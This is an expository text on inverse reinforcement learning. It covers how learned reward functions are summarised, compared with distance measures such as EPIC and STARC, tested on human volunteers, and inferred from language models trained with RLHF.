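IRL needs an outside assumption about how the agent plans, because Mindermann and Armstrong showed that behaviour can't reveal this. A summary of the reward also needs assumptions about its reader. A driver and a map engineer may need different accounts of the same reward, and recordings of traffic wouldn't show which words each of them knows. None of the bounds on computing time or data include the work of finding this out.

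### Going straight from behaviour to a summary

An observer can search directly for a summary that fits the behaviour, without first inferring a table of rewards, as GRACE does when it writes reward programs from demonstrations. There is a simple argument that this can't be much easier than IRL. Someone who has a faithful summary, such as "1 whenever the front door is locked", can recover the whole table by computing the reward for each state. So any quick way to infer a summary from behaviour also gives a quick way to infer the table.

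The argument holds if the summary is precise enough to give a number for every state, which rules out "it guards the building", and if each number is quick to work out. The summary must also fit the behaviour as strictly as the table would have to, because a summary that predicts nine actions out of ten produces a table that does no better. The argument applies only to finding one fitting reward, because a summary of one reward doesn't give us all the others.

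Even where the argument holds, its conclusion is weak. If the observer knows the policy of a maximum-entropy agent, inferring a table takes one logarithm per entry, so summarising could be as hard as IRL without being very hard. For large state spaces, the argument also leaves out the time needed to write the table down. A method might find the front-door rule in a second, while filling in a billion entries takes much longer. Inferring a reward in summary form can therefore be much faster than inferring the table, if a short summary exists and the observer searches among the right candidates. If we instead define IRL as producing anything that returns the reward of a state on request, a precise summary is already a solution to IRL, and the argument is true by definition.

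However, a fast way to produce tables doesn't give us a fast way to summarise them. Turning a rule into a table takes one pass through the states, but recovering a rule from a table requires a search, and often no short rule exists. By the same counting argument as for policies, few of the possible tables have a description much shorter than the table itself. Rewards that people care about are surely more regular than random tables, but IRL doesn't guarantee this.

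To test a candidate summary against behaviour, an observer has to predict what an agent with that reward would do, which usually requires planning, whereas testing it against a finished reward table only requires comparing numbers. But many entries in a finished table are based on few recordings or none, so a summary of it may describe noise. Jenner and Gleave's preprocessed rewards still had noise of this kind. Choosing the summary's form in advance removes much of this noise, but it also removes anything real that the form can't express. Google's linear model, for example, could not single out the gated road in Nottingham.

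## Checking a reward and its summary without human subjects

We can check a summary of a reward against the reward function itself to see whether it is faithful to what the algorithm learned. We can also check it against what the agent does to see whether the algorithm learned the right thing. A computer can do most of this work. If nobody has managed to write a summary, similar methods can at least suggest what the reward depends on.

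### Probing a reward network

In 2020, Michaud and colleagues probed neural networks that compute a reward from images. They made saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect the output. For small images, they calculated how much the reward changes when each pixel changes slightly. For video games, they blurred one region at a time and recorded the effect on the reward. They used these maps to form hypotheses about the reward, then tested them by feeding the network images they had made by hand.

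The reward networks were fitted directly to the true reward on recordings of an expert, rather than inferred by IRL. This should give more accurate rewards than IRL does, but the networks still learned some odd rules.

In one test, an agent moved around a grid, drawn as an 11 × 11 greyscale image, with a goal in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The true reward was 1 when the agent covered the goal and 0 otherwise. The network received one image from before and one from after each move. The true rule needs the first image, which shows where the goal was, but the saliency map showed that the output depended almost entirely on the second. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had learned "0 if a goal is visible after the move, 1 if not". This rule fits the recordings because the goal disappears only when the agent covers it.

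The hand-made images supported this guess. The network gave a reward close to 1 when the image contained no goals. It gave a reward close to 0 when there were two goals and the agent had just covered one of them, and a large negative reward when there were many goals.

Michaud and colleagues then trained agents in a grid with two goals. The learned reward was about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly negative otherwise, while the true reward was 1 and 0. Yet agents trained on the learned reward did almost exactly as well as agents trained on the true one, presumably because reaching a goal still gave a higher reward than not reaching one. The error in the learned reward would matter if the grid contained an object that removed all the goals. An agent trained on the learned reward would go to that object and get no true reward.

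They found something similar in two Atari games. In Seaquest, the network's output depended mostly on the score display, which changes when the player earns a point. In Breakout, the display changes one step too late to be useful, and the output depended on the ball's position. When the researchers hid the score, the Seaquest reward became very noisy, while the Breakout reward stayed the same. The table shows the game scores of agents trained on each reward.

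| Game | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score visible | 360 | 142 |
| Breakout, score hidden | 259 | 90 |
| Seaquest, score visible | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest, score hidden | 934 | 540 |

The saliency maps did not predict which learned reward would train the better agent. Someone who had seen only the maps would have trusted the Breakout network more, but with the score hidden, agents trained on it reached 35% of the score that the true reward produced, compared with 58% for Seaquest. This comparison is rough because the games are different.

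A saliency map treats all changes in reward as equally important. Doubling every reward changes every output without affecting behaviour, while swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may change the outputs only slightly but send the agent somewhere else. Shaping causes the same problem, because a probe of a heavily shaped reward would mostly measure numbers that don't affect what the agent does.

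### Comparing a path with an alternative

Probing one image at a time also reveals little about plans that take several steps. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner et al., 2024) instead compares a stretch of the agent's behaviour with an alternative that starts in the same state, and gives the average reward of each. If driving straight earns 4 and swerving towards the next lane earns 2, a reader might guess that the reward penalises swerving.

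There are far too many possible pairs to show, so a search algorithm looks for informative ones. It scores each pair on six criteria:

- **Validity:** the two rewards differ by a large amount.
- **Proximity:** the two paths are otherwise similar.
- **Diversity:** the pair differs from those already shown.
- **State importance:** the paths split where the agent strongly prefers some actions to others.
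- **Realisticness:** the alternative earns a high reward, so an agent trained on this reward might plausibly take it.
- **Sparsity:** both paths are short.

These criteria can conflict. For example, longer and less similar paths tend to have a larger difference in reward, so improving validity can worsen sparsity and proximity. The algorithm therefore maximises a weighted sum of the six criteria.

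Wehner and colleagues tested the method on a small grid representing a burning building, where the agent earns 10 for each person it rescues and 1 for each step it spends using a fire extinguisher. They learned a reward from 1,000 expert demonstrations with Fu and colleagues' IRL algorithm. In place of a human reader, they used a neural network. It was trained on 800 pairs of paths, described by 46 hand-made features such as the number of people saved, and then predicted the rewards of paths it had not seen.

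The network's predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the learned reward, which accounts for about 36% of the variation. Pairs chosen at random were much less informative than pairs chosen by the search. The researchers suggest that the network may have had too few examples or the wrong features. They also found that the learned reward was noisy and gave different values to situations that looked alike. They tested one reward in one environment.

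A neural network is also an imperfect substitute for a person. Giving more weight to validity made the pairs more informative for the network, but giving more weight to sparsity had little effect or made them slightly worse. A person, who can compare only a few things at once, might well prefer the shorter paths.

Shaping can also make these pairs misleading. In the shaped corridor table, for example, the worse of the two moves from B has the higher reward. The search already gives both paths the same start and length. If it also made them end in the same state, shaping would have almost no effect on the comparison when γ is close to 1, as it was in this experiment.

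### Simpler models and corrections

Another approach replaces the reward network with a simpler model that people can read. Michaud and colleagues describe a method by Jacob Russell and Eugene Santos (2019), who fit a decision tree to the reward. Russell and Santos rank the features twice, by their importance across all states and by their importance for the reward of an individual state. They take large agreement between the two rankings as a reason to trust the explanation.

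Michaud and colleagues object that the network may have faults that the simpler model leaves out. For example, in the corridor with a bonus of 0.08 for going left at A, the rule "1 for entering E, 0 otherwise" gets nine of the ten entries exactly right but wrongly predicts what an agent at A will do. So a small average error in the rewards does not guarantee a small error in the predicted behaviour.

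An explanation can also help correct the reward. In *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (2023), Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein give the example of a self-driving car whose training data always show drivers stopping for a pedestrian with dogs. The data would fit a reward that favours stopping for pedestrians, for pedestrians with dogs, for either pedestrians or dogs, or for any object. The system picks the most probable reward and explains it in a chosen situation by giving the influence of each feature. In an example from their follow-up, *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (2024), the influence is 0.5 for a pedestrian and dogs together but only 0.15 for dogs, which suggests that the car might not stop for a dog on its own. If a tester rejects the explanation and chooses a better one from another candidate reward, the system discards the rewards that conflict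 with that choice.

Feedback on explanations of a reward can reveal errors about situations that never occur in the data. In one test environment, the training data contained no lava. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the weight on lava is the same in every state, so an explanation of a state without lava still shows that weight. In new layouts that did contain lava, agents trained without this feedback scored −7.7 on average, while agents trained with it scored −2.5, the best possible result. For weighted sums, accuracy in new layouts stopped improving after 128 recordings, because further recordings from the same source contained nothing new.

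The form of the explanation can determine whether feedback helps or hurts. The saliency maps tested show the size of each feature's influence but not its sign. In the environment with dogs, feedback on these maps lowered the average score from −4.2 to −15.6, while feedback on explanations with signs raised it to −2.0.

The tester must be able to recognise a good explanation. If the reward is a weighted sum, a tester who supplies the correct explanation is telling the system the true weights. This is reasonable for engineers who know what they want a car to do, but it does not help a biologist who is trying to find out what an animal wants.

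### Measuring the distance between two rewards

If a summary is precise enough to give a number for every transition, we can compare it directly with the full reward. A good measure of distance should ignore shaping and scale. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed one called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first replaces each reward R(s,a,s′) with

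C(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM.

Here m(s) is the average reward for taking a random action in state s and moving to a random state, and M is the average of m over all states. Shaping with a potential Φ lowers every reward for leaving s by Φ(s), so it also lowers m(s) by Φ(s), and subtracting m(s) cancels the change. The term γm(s′) likewise cancels the potential of the next state, and γM removes the remaining constant.

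EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two sets of adjusted rewards over a chosen collection of transitions. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2),

which is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, and 1 for exact opposites.

In the corridor, the EPIC distance between "reach E" and the shaped table that we read as "do not turn back" is 0. But suppose a reader remembers only the words and takes them to mean −1 for any move that doesn't go forward and 0 for everything else, including staying at E. With equal weight on all 25 ordered pairs of states, the distance between this reading and "reach E" is 0.57. The EPIC distance therefore shows that the short reading has lost information about the reward, although "always go right" is optimal under both rewards.

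Sixteen of those 25 pairs are moves that the corridor doesn't allow, such as jumping from A to D. Gleave and colleagues include such moves because they may become possible in another environment. But according to *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), EPIC then depends on a learned reward's values outside its training data, where they are inaccurate. Missing data also cause problems. In a simulation with eight states, *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) used 1,000 rewards that were identical apart from shaping, so their adjusted values should have been identical. They were when the data covered every transition, but when about 77% of transitions were missing, the adjusted value for one transition had a standard deviation of 7.4 across the 1,000 rewards, even though every reward was 1 before shaping.

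The EPIC distance between two rewards puts an upper limit on how much an agent can lose by optimising one instead of the other. This limit is proportional to the distance, but it can be far above the largest possible loss. For the two corridor readings, Gleave and colleagues' formula gives a limit of about 1,800 if we weight all transitions equally, but an agent can lose at most 1.

STARC, or Standardised Reward Comparison, is a later family of measures by Skalse and colleagues that takes the environment into account. It removes shaping and any redistribution of reward among the possible outcomes of an action, divides each reward by its overall size, and measures the distance between the results. The distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues prove that the worst possible loss from using the wrong reward lies between two constant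 multiples of the distance. A large STARC distance therefore means that some policy that ranks higher under one reward is much worse under the other, which a large EPIC distance does not guarantee.

On 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random environments, STARC had a correlation of 0.86 with the loss from optimising the wrong reward, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. In a simulated robot arm with continuous movements, the distance had to be estimated from samples, and noise pushed the estimates up. A reward equivalent to the true one had an estimated distance of 0.90, although the right answer was 0. The estimates still ranked the rewards in the expected order, with the exact opposite of the true reward furthest away at 1.71.

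These measures can show that a summary is close to the learned reward. We can also use them to check whether the learned reward is close to the agent's real one, but only when we know the real one, which in practice means in simulations and benchmarks.

### Retraining and held-out behaviour

A more common check is to train a new agent on the reward and watch what it does. Gleave and colleagues did this in a maze where the agent must get around a wall to reach a goal, then repeated it with the wall moved. The table gives the agents' average total under the true reward, where numbers closer to zero are better. It also gives each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward, computed on transitions from a random agent and on transitions from a mixture of random and expert behaviour.

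| Reward used for training | Distance, random moves | Distance, mixture | Total, original maze | Total, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to the true reward | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| IRL, reward depends on state | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| IRL, reward depends on state and action | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
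| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Both IRL rewards came from Fu and colleagues' algorithm, which trains an agent alongside the reward. Those agents did well in the original maze, with totals of −5.4 and −5.1, so their behaviour gave no sign of a problem. But new agents trained from scratch on the finished rewards failed badly. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable for the moves the first agents made, but not for the different moves a new agent tries while learning.

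The researchers designed the "Mirage" reward with a flaw that such measures could miss. It equals the true reward except near one distant spot, where it is higher than at the real goal. An agent moving at random rarely gets there, so the first distance is tiny. The mixture covers more of the maze and reveals the difference. Any test that treats a reward as a black box can find faults only in the transitions it includes.

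We can test a summary in the same way by training one agent on the summary and another on the full reward, then comparing their behaviour. Any difference may come from the training algorithm rather than the summary. Even if the agents behave alike, the summary may still be wrong about anything they had no reason to do. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks A first but C above B. An agent with that reward correctly goes to A, but if A is closed, it goes to C instead of B.

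Predicting held-out recordings, as Ziebart and colleagues did with Pittsburgh taxi drivers, tests the summary against the agent itself and avoids the computation that training requires. But recordings held out at random come from the same environment as the rest. All three readings of the corridor predict every held-out walk from A to E perfectly, and so does log π, which only restates the policy. Holding out all the trips made under particular circumstances, such as on days when a certain bridge was closed, is more informative.

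### Opening a shortcut

We can sometimes change the circumstances so that two summaries conflict. Suppose someone adds a door to the corridor, leading directly from A to E. The original reward table has no entry for this move, so a reader has to work out its reward from the summary.

If the summary is "reach E", using the door is worth 1, because the agent enters E on its first step. Walking is worth 0.729, so the reader predicts that the agent will use the door. If the summary is "do not turn back", which gives 0 for any forward move, both routes are worth 0 and the reader can't predict which one the agent will take. The two summaries agreed about the best action in every state of the old corridor, but they no longer agree when the corridor has a door.

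The STARC distance also reflects this change. With "always go right" as the reference policy and distances scaled from 0 to 1, the two readings are 0.15 apart in the old corridor, because they differ on which mistakes are worse. Adding the door increases the distance to 0.38.

The third reading, that every step carries the same penalty until the agent gets out, also predicts that the agent will use the door, so this test can't distinguish it from "reach E". Replacing the shortcut with a second exit, so that going left at A takes the agent outside, would distinguish them. An agent whose goal is to reach E will ignore the new exit, while an agent that only minimises its total penalty will leave by the nearest one.

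| Summary | Shortcut from A to E | Second exit to the left of A |
|---|---|---|
| Reach E | Uses it (1 against 0.729) | Walks to E (0.729 against 0) |
| Do not turn back | No preference (0 against 0) | Walks to E (0 against −1) |
| Every step costs the same | Uses it (−0.111 against −0.382) | Uses the exit (−0.111 against −0.382) |

It takes both columns to separate all three summaries. Before anyone builds a door, the observer can use a little arithmetic to compare the predictions and work out which experiment is worth running.

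An agent that walks past the shortcut may not have noticed it, or may be following a habit, so the observer should give it time to explore before rejecting "reach E". An observer of taxi drivers or wild animals usually can't build anything and has to wait for a change such as a road closure or a flood.

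## Testing whether people understand the reward

A summary can pass all of these checks and still be useless to its reader. To test whether such explanations help, researchers have explained reward functions to volunteers and measured what they learned. The results depend heavily on the task the volunteers were given.

### Four tests of understanding

A researcher can test whether someone understands a reward by asking them to state its weights, rank several behaviours, predict what the agent will do somewhere new, or correct a reward that a robot has learned wrongly. A person can pass one of these tests and fail another.

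For example, in the town where all traffic moves at 1 km a minute, someone who has a driver's weights wrong can still predict every route until the ring road opens. Even someone who knows which weight is larger can't always predict a route. The ring road saves 2 minutes but adds 4 km, so a driver uses it only if a minute matters more than twice as much as a kilometre.

Ranking behaviours is also a separate skill. Someone who remembers the corridor's reward as "−1 for every move left" knows the best action in every state, but would put some pairs of imperfect walks in the wrong order. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score for how well a person's ranking of behaviours agrees with the ranking a reward implies. The paper uses the score to check whether a reward captures what the person wants, but it could also test whether someone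 has understood a summary.

Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, tested four measures of how closely a person's idea of a reward matches the agent's. A statistical analysis of which measures rise and fall together found two components, one for features and weights and one for behaviour. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, use one measure of each type. For the first, called feature ranking, a person puts the features in order of weight, and the researchers split this order into pairs such as "time matters more than distance". The score is

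FR = (pairs in both the person's order and the true order) / (pairs in either order).

Suppose the true order is time, distance, turns, and the person answers time, turns, distance. The two orders contain four distinct ordered pairs between them and share two, so the score is 0.5.

For the second measure, called best demonstration, the person draws the path they think is best. The score is

BD = 1 − (R(best path) − R(person's path)) / (R(best path) − R(worst path)),

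where R is a path's total under the true reward. The best path scores 1 and the worst scores 0.

People also seem to find it easier to read a reward than to write one. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, recruited 30 people, most of whom had never taken a course in AI. Fifteen of them saw rewards written as tables of points, such as 50 points for ending the task while the robot is holding the suitcase. For each table, they chose which of three videos showed the resulting behaviour, and were right 91% of the time. The other fifteen watched a video and filled in the table themselves, which amounts to doing IRL by hand. Of their tables, 47% would have produced the behaviour in the video. Guessing would give 33% on the first task and far less on the second, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

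Most of the correct tables had more non-zero entries than necessary, and only 2% of all answers were both correct and as short as possible. People who infer a reward by hand evidently don't aim for the sparsest one.

Rani and colleagues also tested plain lists of goals, which seem a more natural summary. Participants correctly predicted behaviour from goals 93% of the time, about as often as from rewards, although 87% of them found goals easier. When participants wrote the goals themselves, only 18% of the answers were correct. Many participants listed facts that were true only partway through, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase" when the robot later put it down. Five more people watched videos that highlighted when a fact stopped being true, and they got 73% of goals and 67% of rewards right.

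### Showing the weights or showing the behaviour

In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), the roboticists Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah divide explanations of rewards into two types. Feature-space explanations describe the reward's features and their weights, for example in a bar chart. Policy-space explanations show examples of what the agent does. Sanneman and Shah were interested in robots that are still learning what a person wants, because someone who can see what the robot has misunderstood can teach it more efficiently.

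Someone given the reward weights still has to plan to predict behaviour, while someone given examples of behaviour has to infer the reward.

Sanneman and Shah compared a broad range of reward explanations in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). As the number of features in the reward grew, people understood it less well and reported a higher mental workload. Showing people the reward directly worked well regardless of the number of features. Lee reports in *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations* (2024) that, in both of the study's environments, this worked better than Highlights, a method that shows the agent acting in states where the choice of action matters most. Some of this advantage may come from testing people on the reward's weights, which one group had just been shown.

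However, full or nearly full information about the reward was also associated with a higher workload. Abstractions, which group related features, supported understanding second best, after direct information. When the reward had many features, abstractions were also associated with a lower workload, and people rated them more highly.

Sanneman's thesis reports experiments that also varied how many tasks people had to do while receiving the explanation and how many robots shared the work. Overall, the results again suggested a trade-off between complete information and workload, and the best way to group the features depended on the setting and the user. People rated scenarios with more robots more highly, possibly because each robot then had a simpler plan.

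### Trading understanding against workload

In their 2023 study, Sanneman and colleagues looked for a way to calculate this trade-off before showing an explanation to anyone. They used the information bottleneck, a method that groups situations so that the groups say as much as possible about the reward while staying simple. It chooses the grouping Z that maximises

I(Y;Z) − β I(X;Z),

where X is the situation, Y is its reward and I measures shared information in bits. The second term, I(X;Z), is the complexity of the grouping. It is zero if everything is in one group and at most 3 bits if there are eight groups. A larger β gives fewer groups.

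They also measured distortion, the average squared error of the best guess at a square's reward given only its group. If a group contains two squares with rewards of 0.2 and 0.6, the best guess is 0.4. Each guess is off by 0.2, so the distortion for that group is 0.2² = 0.04.

In the first experiment, people saw a 5 × 5 grid coloured by group and had to find the most rewarding path across it. The reward either fell steadily with distance from one square or was random. In the second, people collected coloured samples on a separate grid, and the reward depended on the amount of blue in a colour. To vary distortion without changing complexity, the researchers included groupings made without regard to the reward, such as vertical strips of the first grid. After excluding incomplete responses and people who failed attention checks, they had 45 participants in each experiment. The table shows correlations.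 The workload scores come from the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire.

| Reward | Distortion and feature ranking | Distortion and best demonstration | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, falls with distance | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Grid, random | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Colour, continuous | −0.47 | Not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colour, with jumps | −0.40 | Not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

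When Sanneman and colleagues combined the two rewards in each experiment and allowed for differences between people, the link between complexity and workload was significant in both experiments. The link between distortion and best demonstration still did not hold in the colour experiment. They suggest that some people found the best path by luck and others had trouble applying a colour chart to a separate grid. So people could learn something about which colours were valuable without being able to use it reliably to choose a path.

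The correlation of −0.97 shows that people could read the map, which is useful to know, but it is less impressive than it looks because the map already contained the answer. If a map puts two squares in the same group, nobody can tell from the map which has the higher reward, so a coarse or misleading map limits the score however well people read it. The method also needs the true reward to produce good groupings.

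### Learning a reward from chosen examples

People can learn a lot about a reward from a few well-chosen examples. If a delivery robot takes two extra steps to avoid a patch of mud, the penalty for crossing the mud must be at least as large as the penalty for two steps. If it crosses the mud when the detour would take four extra steps, the penalty for the mud is at most that of four steps. Ng and Russell's linear programme uses the same kind of inequalities, but here a person has to work them out.

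Huang, Held and colleagues tested this with a simulated self-driving car in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (2017). The car's reward had five features, including its distance from another car and how sharply it accelerated. A single example let a perfect IRL learner rule out every other candidate reward. The researchers expected people to be less exact, so they also chose examples for imagined learners who keep a candidate reward if the path it predicts is close to the one they saw.

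The researchers recruited 191 people and kept the 161 who passed an attention check. After watching the examples, each person saw six new traffic situations and picked which of four paths the car would take. Seeing more examples didn't help, as the number of examples had a correlation of only 0.03 with performance. In a later comparison, people did significantly better than with random examples when the researchers chose examples using the best model of an imperfect learner and made sure they covered every type of manoeuvre. Covering every type with otherwise random examples gave no significant improvement.

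An example is most informative when it surprises the learner. In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lee, Admoni and Simmons therefore chose demonstrations that differed from what a person would expect after seeing the previous ones. Lee reports that people taught this way did better on difficult tests but worse on easy ones than people taught with an earlier method that did not model the learner's expectations.

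Lee's thesis then added tests during the lessons. One group saw only demonstrations. A second group also took tests and received feedback, and a third got extra demonstrations and tests on any point they had misunderstood, until they answered correctly. Each group had 68 people and the same typical number of demonstrations and tests. Everyone learned about two robots, one delivering packages and one using a skateboard, and then drew the path each would take in six new layouts. Lee measured regret, meaning how much less reward a person's path earned than the best path.

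| Teaching | Average regret | Regret, skateboard only | Correct signs, delivery | Correct signs, skateboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.42 | 0.62 | 34 of 66 | 36 of 66 |
| With tests and feedback | 0.29 | – | 37 of 68 | 34 of 66 |
| With extra teaching after mistakes | 0.24 | 0.33 | 40 of 68 | 37 of 68 |

The extra teaching cut average regret by 43% compared with demonstrations alone, mostly because of the skateboard task. When Lee counted only whether each path was exactly optimal, the groups did not differ significantly. The groups also gave similar ratings of how well they understood the robots, even though the third group predicted better.

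The last two columns come from a question Lee added as an exploratory measure. Participants knew which features mattered and had to guess their weights, but Lee scored only whether each weight had the right sign. Nearly half got this wrong. In the skateboard task, the extra teaching almost halved regret but did not change how many people got the signs right. Lee suggests that people may have imitated the robot's behaviour instead of inferring its reward, especially in the harder task. If so, they learned something closer to a policy than to a reward.

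### Correcting a robot's reward

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, tested whether an explanation of what a robot hasn't learned helps people to teach it. Suppose someone shows a robot arm how to carry a mug of coffee, concentrating on keeping it upright, and the mug passes a laptop at a different distance each time. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't mind how close it gets to the laptop or wasn't paying attention to it. Merker and colleagues represent attention by adding a number βᵢ for each feature to the maximum-entropy model:

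P(path) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(path)).

Here φᵢ is the path's total for feature i, θᵢ is the feature's weight in the reward, and βᵢ is how consistently the person attends to it. If βᵢ is zero, the demonstrations fit every possible θᵢ equally well. The method selects features that vary a lot between demonstrations, and the person then gives new demonstrations that focus on them. In simulations, this usually recovered the reward with fewer extra demonstrations than selecting features at random.

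The researchers then ran an experiment with twelve people and a real robot arm. Everyone knew the four aims from the start: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and keep away from electronics and from people. Each participant taught the robot in three conditions, and the researchers balanced the order. In one condition, the robot only asked for demonstrations. In another, it first carried out the movement that was best under its current estimate of the reward, called a rollout. In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about. The researchers chose this feature themselves, so the explanation was always correct.

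After a practice round, participants gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks, for a total of 216. In one task the robot needed to learn about distance from people, and in the other about distance from the laptop. The researchers added each person's demonstrations to a fixed initial set, learned a new reward, and measured the change in the true reward of the paths it favoured. On their scale, the true rewards of the worst and best available paths differ by 1.

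| Condition | Change in true reward | Workload score | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 people |
| Rollout | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 people |
| Explanation | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 people |

The difference in reward between the conditions was statistically significant (F(2,22) = 14.94, p < 0.001) but small. The explanation condition ended up 0.039 above no guidance and 0.037 above the rollout, or about 4% of the scale. Workload and preference did not differ significantly. Some people who preferred the rollout liked having a specific movement to correct, while some who preferred the explanation liked being able to concentrate on one thing.

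The improvement also depended on how the algorithm used the demonstrations. In the explanation condition, it assumed that people focused mainly on the named feature in the new demonstrations and on the other features in the initial ones. Without this assumption, the change was −0.017, about the same as in the other two conditions. When the researchers made the same assumption in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The explanation may therefore have helped mainly by providing information about what each demonstration was meant to show, rather than by greatly improving the demonstrations.

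After the explanation, most people reported emphasising the named feature, whereas after a rollout they often misidentified what the robot needed to learn. But they interpreted the explanation in different ways. When the robot said it was uncertain about distance to the laptop, some participants showed it a safe working distance and others moved the mug as far away as possible. Their average distance was almost the same as without guidance (0.380 against 0.378 on the study's scale), but the distances varied about twice as much from person to person. Merker and colleagues suggest showing people the intended behaviour as well as naming the feature, which would combine Sanneman and Shah's two types of explanation.

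### When nobody knows the features

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers already knew the true reward and which features it used, and they usually told participants the features. The tasks were also small. Lee's delivery and skateboard grids had 10 and 24 squares, and the tasks in Rani and colleagues' study had six or seven facts each. The experiments therefore test whether people can understand a summary that somebody already has, not whether anyone could have discovered it. The counterfactual trajectories in the previous section are closer to a tool for discovery, but Wehner and colleagues tested them on a neural network instead of people.

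A biologist studying mice has no true reward to compare against, so can't calculate feature ranking, best demonstration or regret. The biologist could still ask volunteers to read a summary, such as "it wants water first and then home", and predict where the mice will go after someone moves the water port. A computer could make the same prediction by planning with the full learned reward. If the computer's prediction is right and the volunteers' are wrong, the problem is the summary or how they read it. If both are wrong, the learned reward or the assumptions about how mice plan are probably wrong, and a clearer summary won't help.

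## Inferring the rewards of language models

Researchers can train a language model on a reward they know, infer a reward from the model's answers, and compare the two, which a biologist studying mice cannot do.

IRL applies to text if we treat writing as a sequence of actions. The state is the prompt plus what the model has written so far, and an action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The dynamics are trivial because choosing a token adds it to the text. Nobody could write out the reward table, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single prompt has about 10^94 possible answers of 20 tokens.

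The rewards for single tokens would mean little. Only one sequence of choices leads to any given partial answer, so potential shaping can move reward freely from one token to the next. Suppose we add 1 to the reward for opening with "Sorry" and subtract 1 from the reward for every token that could come immediately after it. Without discounting, every complete answer that begins with "Sorry" keeps the same total reward. Giving one reward to the whole answer is simpler, and most of the work below does this.

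Many language models have already been trained with a reward of this kind, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, people first compare pairs of answers. A second language model, the reward model, then learns to score the answers people chose more highly. Under the usual formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward model's score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If A scores 1 point higher than B, about 73% of people would choose A. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the original model so that its answers score highly.

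The reward used to train a language model exists before anyone does IRL, but it is a large neural network, and outsiders often have no access to it. Some researchers try to infer it from the trained model's answers. Others examine the reward model itself or the human comparisons it was trained on.

### Recovering a reward for avoiding toxic text

In *Insights from the Inverse* (2024, revised 2025), Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the true reward. They then applied maximum-margin IRL, which, like Ng and Russell's method, searches for a reward that scores the expert's behaviour well above the alternatives. The expert examples were non-toxic outputs from the trained model, and the alternatives were toxic outputs from the model before this training. The loss doubled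 the penalty when the toxic output got the higher reward.

The inferred rewards classified held-out sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84.15% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger one. These figures are less informative than they seem, because the researchers had already sorted the examples by toxicity, so the fitting was close to training an ordinary toxicity classifier. Both inferred rewards also matched the labels slightly better than the true reward did. This is odd for a reconstruction, since a perfect copy would have made the same mistakes as the original.

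They also trained new models on the inferred rewards. The table shows how often each model produced toxic text on a standard set of prompts.

| Model | Before RLHF | RLHF with the true reward | RLHF with the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| 410 million parameters | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

The inferred reward worked about as well as the true one for the smaller model. The true reward had hardly any effect on the larger model, so a similar result with the inferred reward is little evidence that the inference succeeded.

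Joselowitz and colleagues chose a linear reward, w·φ, whose weights are hard to interpret. In their experiments, φ was the language model's own internal representation of the text, a list of hundreds of numbers that have no names, so a weight of 0.3 on the 212th number can't be put into words. They justified the linear form by saying that each coordinate of φ has a "clear, human-interpretable meaning", so the weights would show what the model promotes and suppresses. This would be true if φ counted slurs or measured sentiment, which they mention as options.

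Even the pattern of weights is partly arbitrary, because it depends on the choice of axes. Suppose the representation has two coordinates, x and y, and the reward is x + y. The two seem equally important. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the new coordinates are u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2, and the reward is √2u. Every text still gets the same reward, but the formula now depends only on u.

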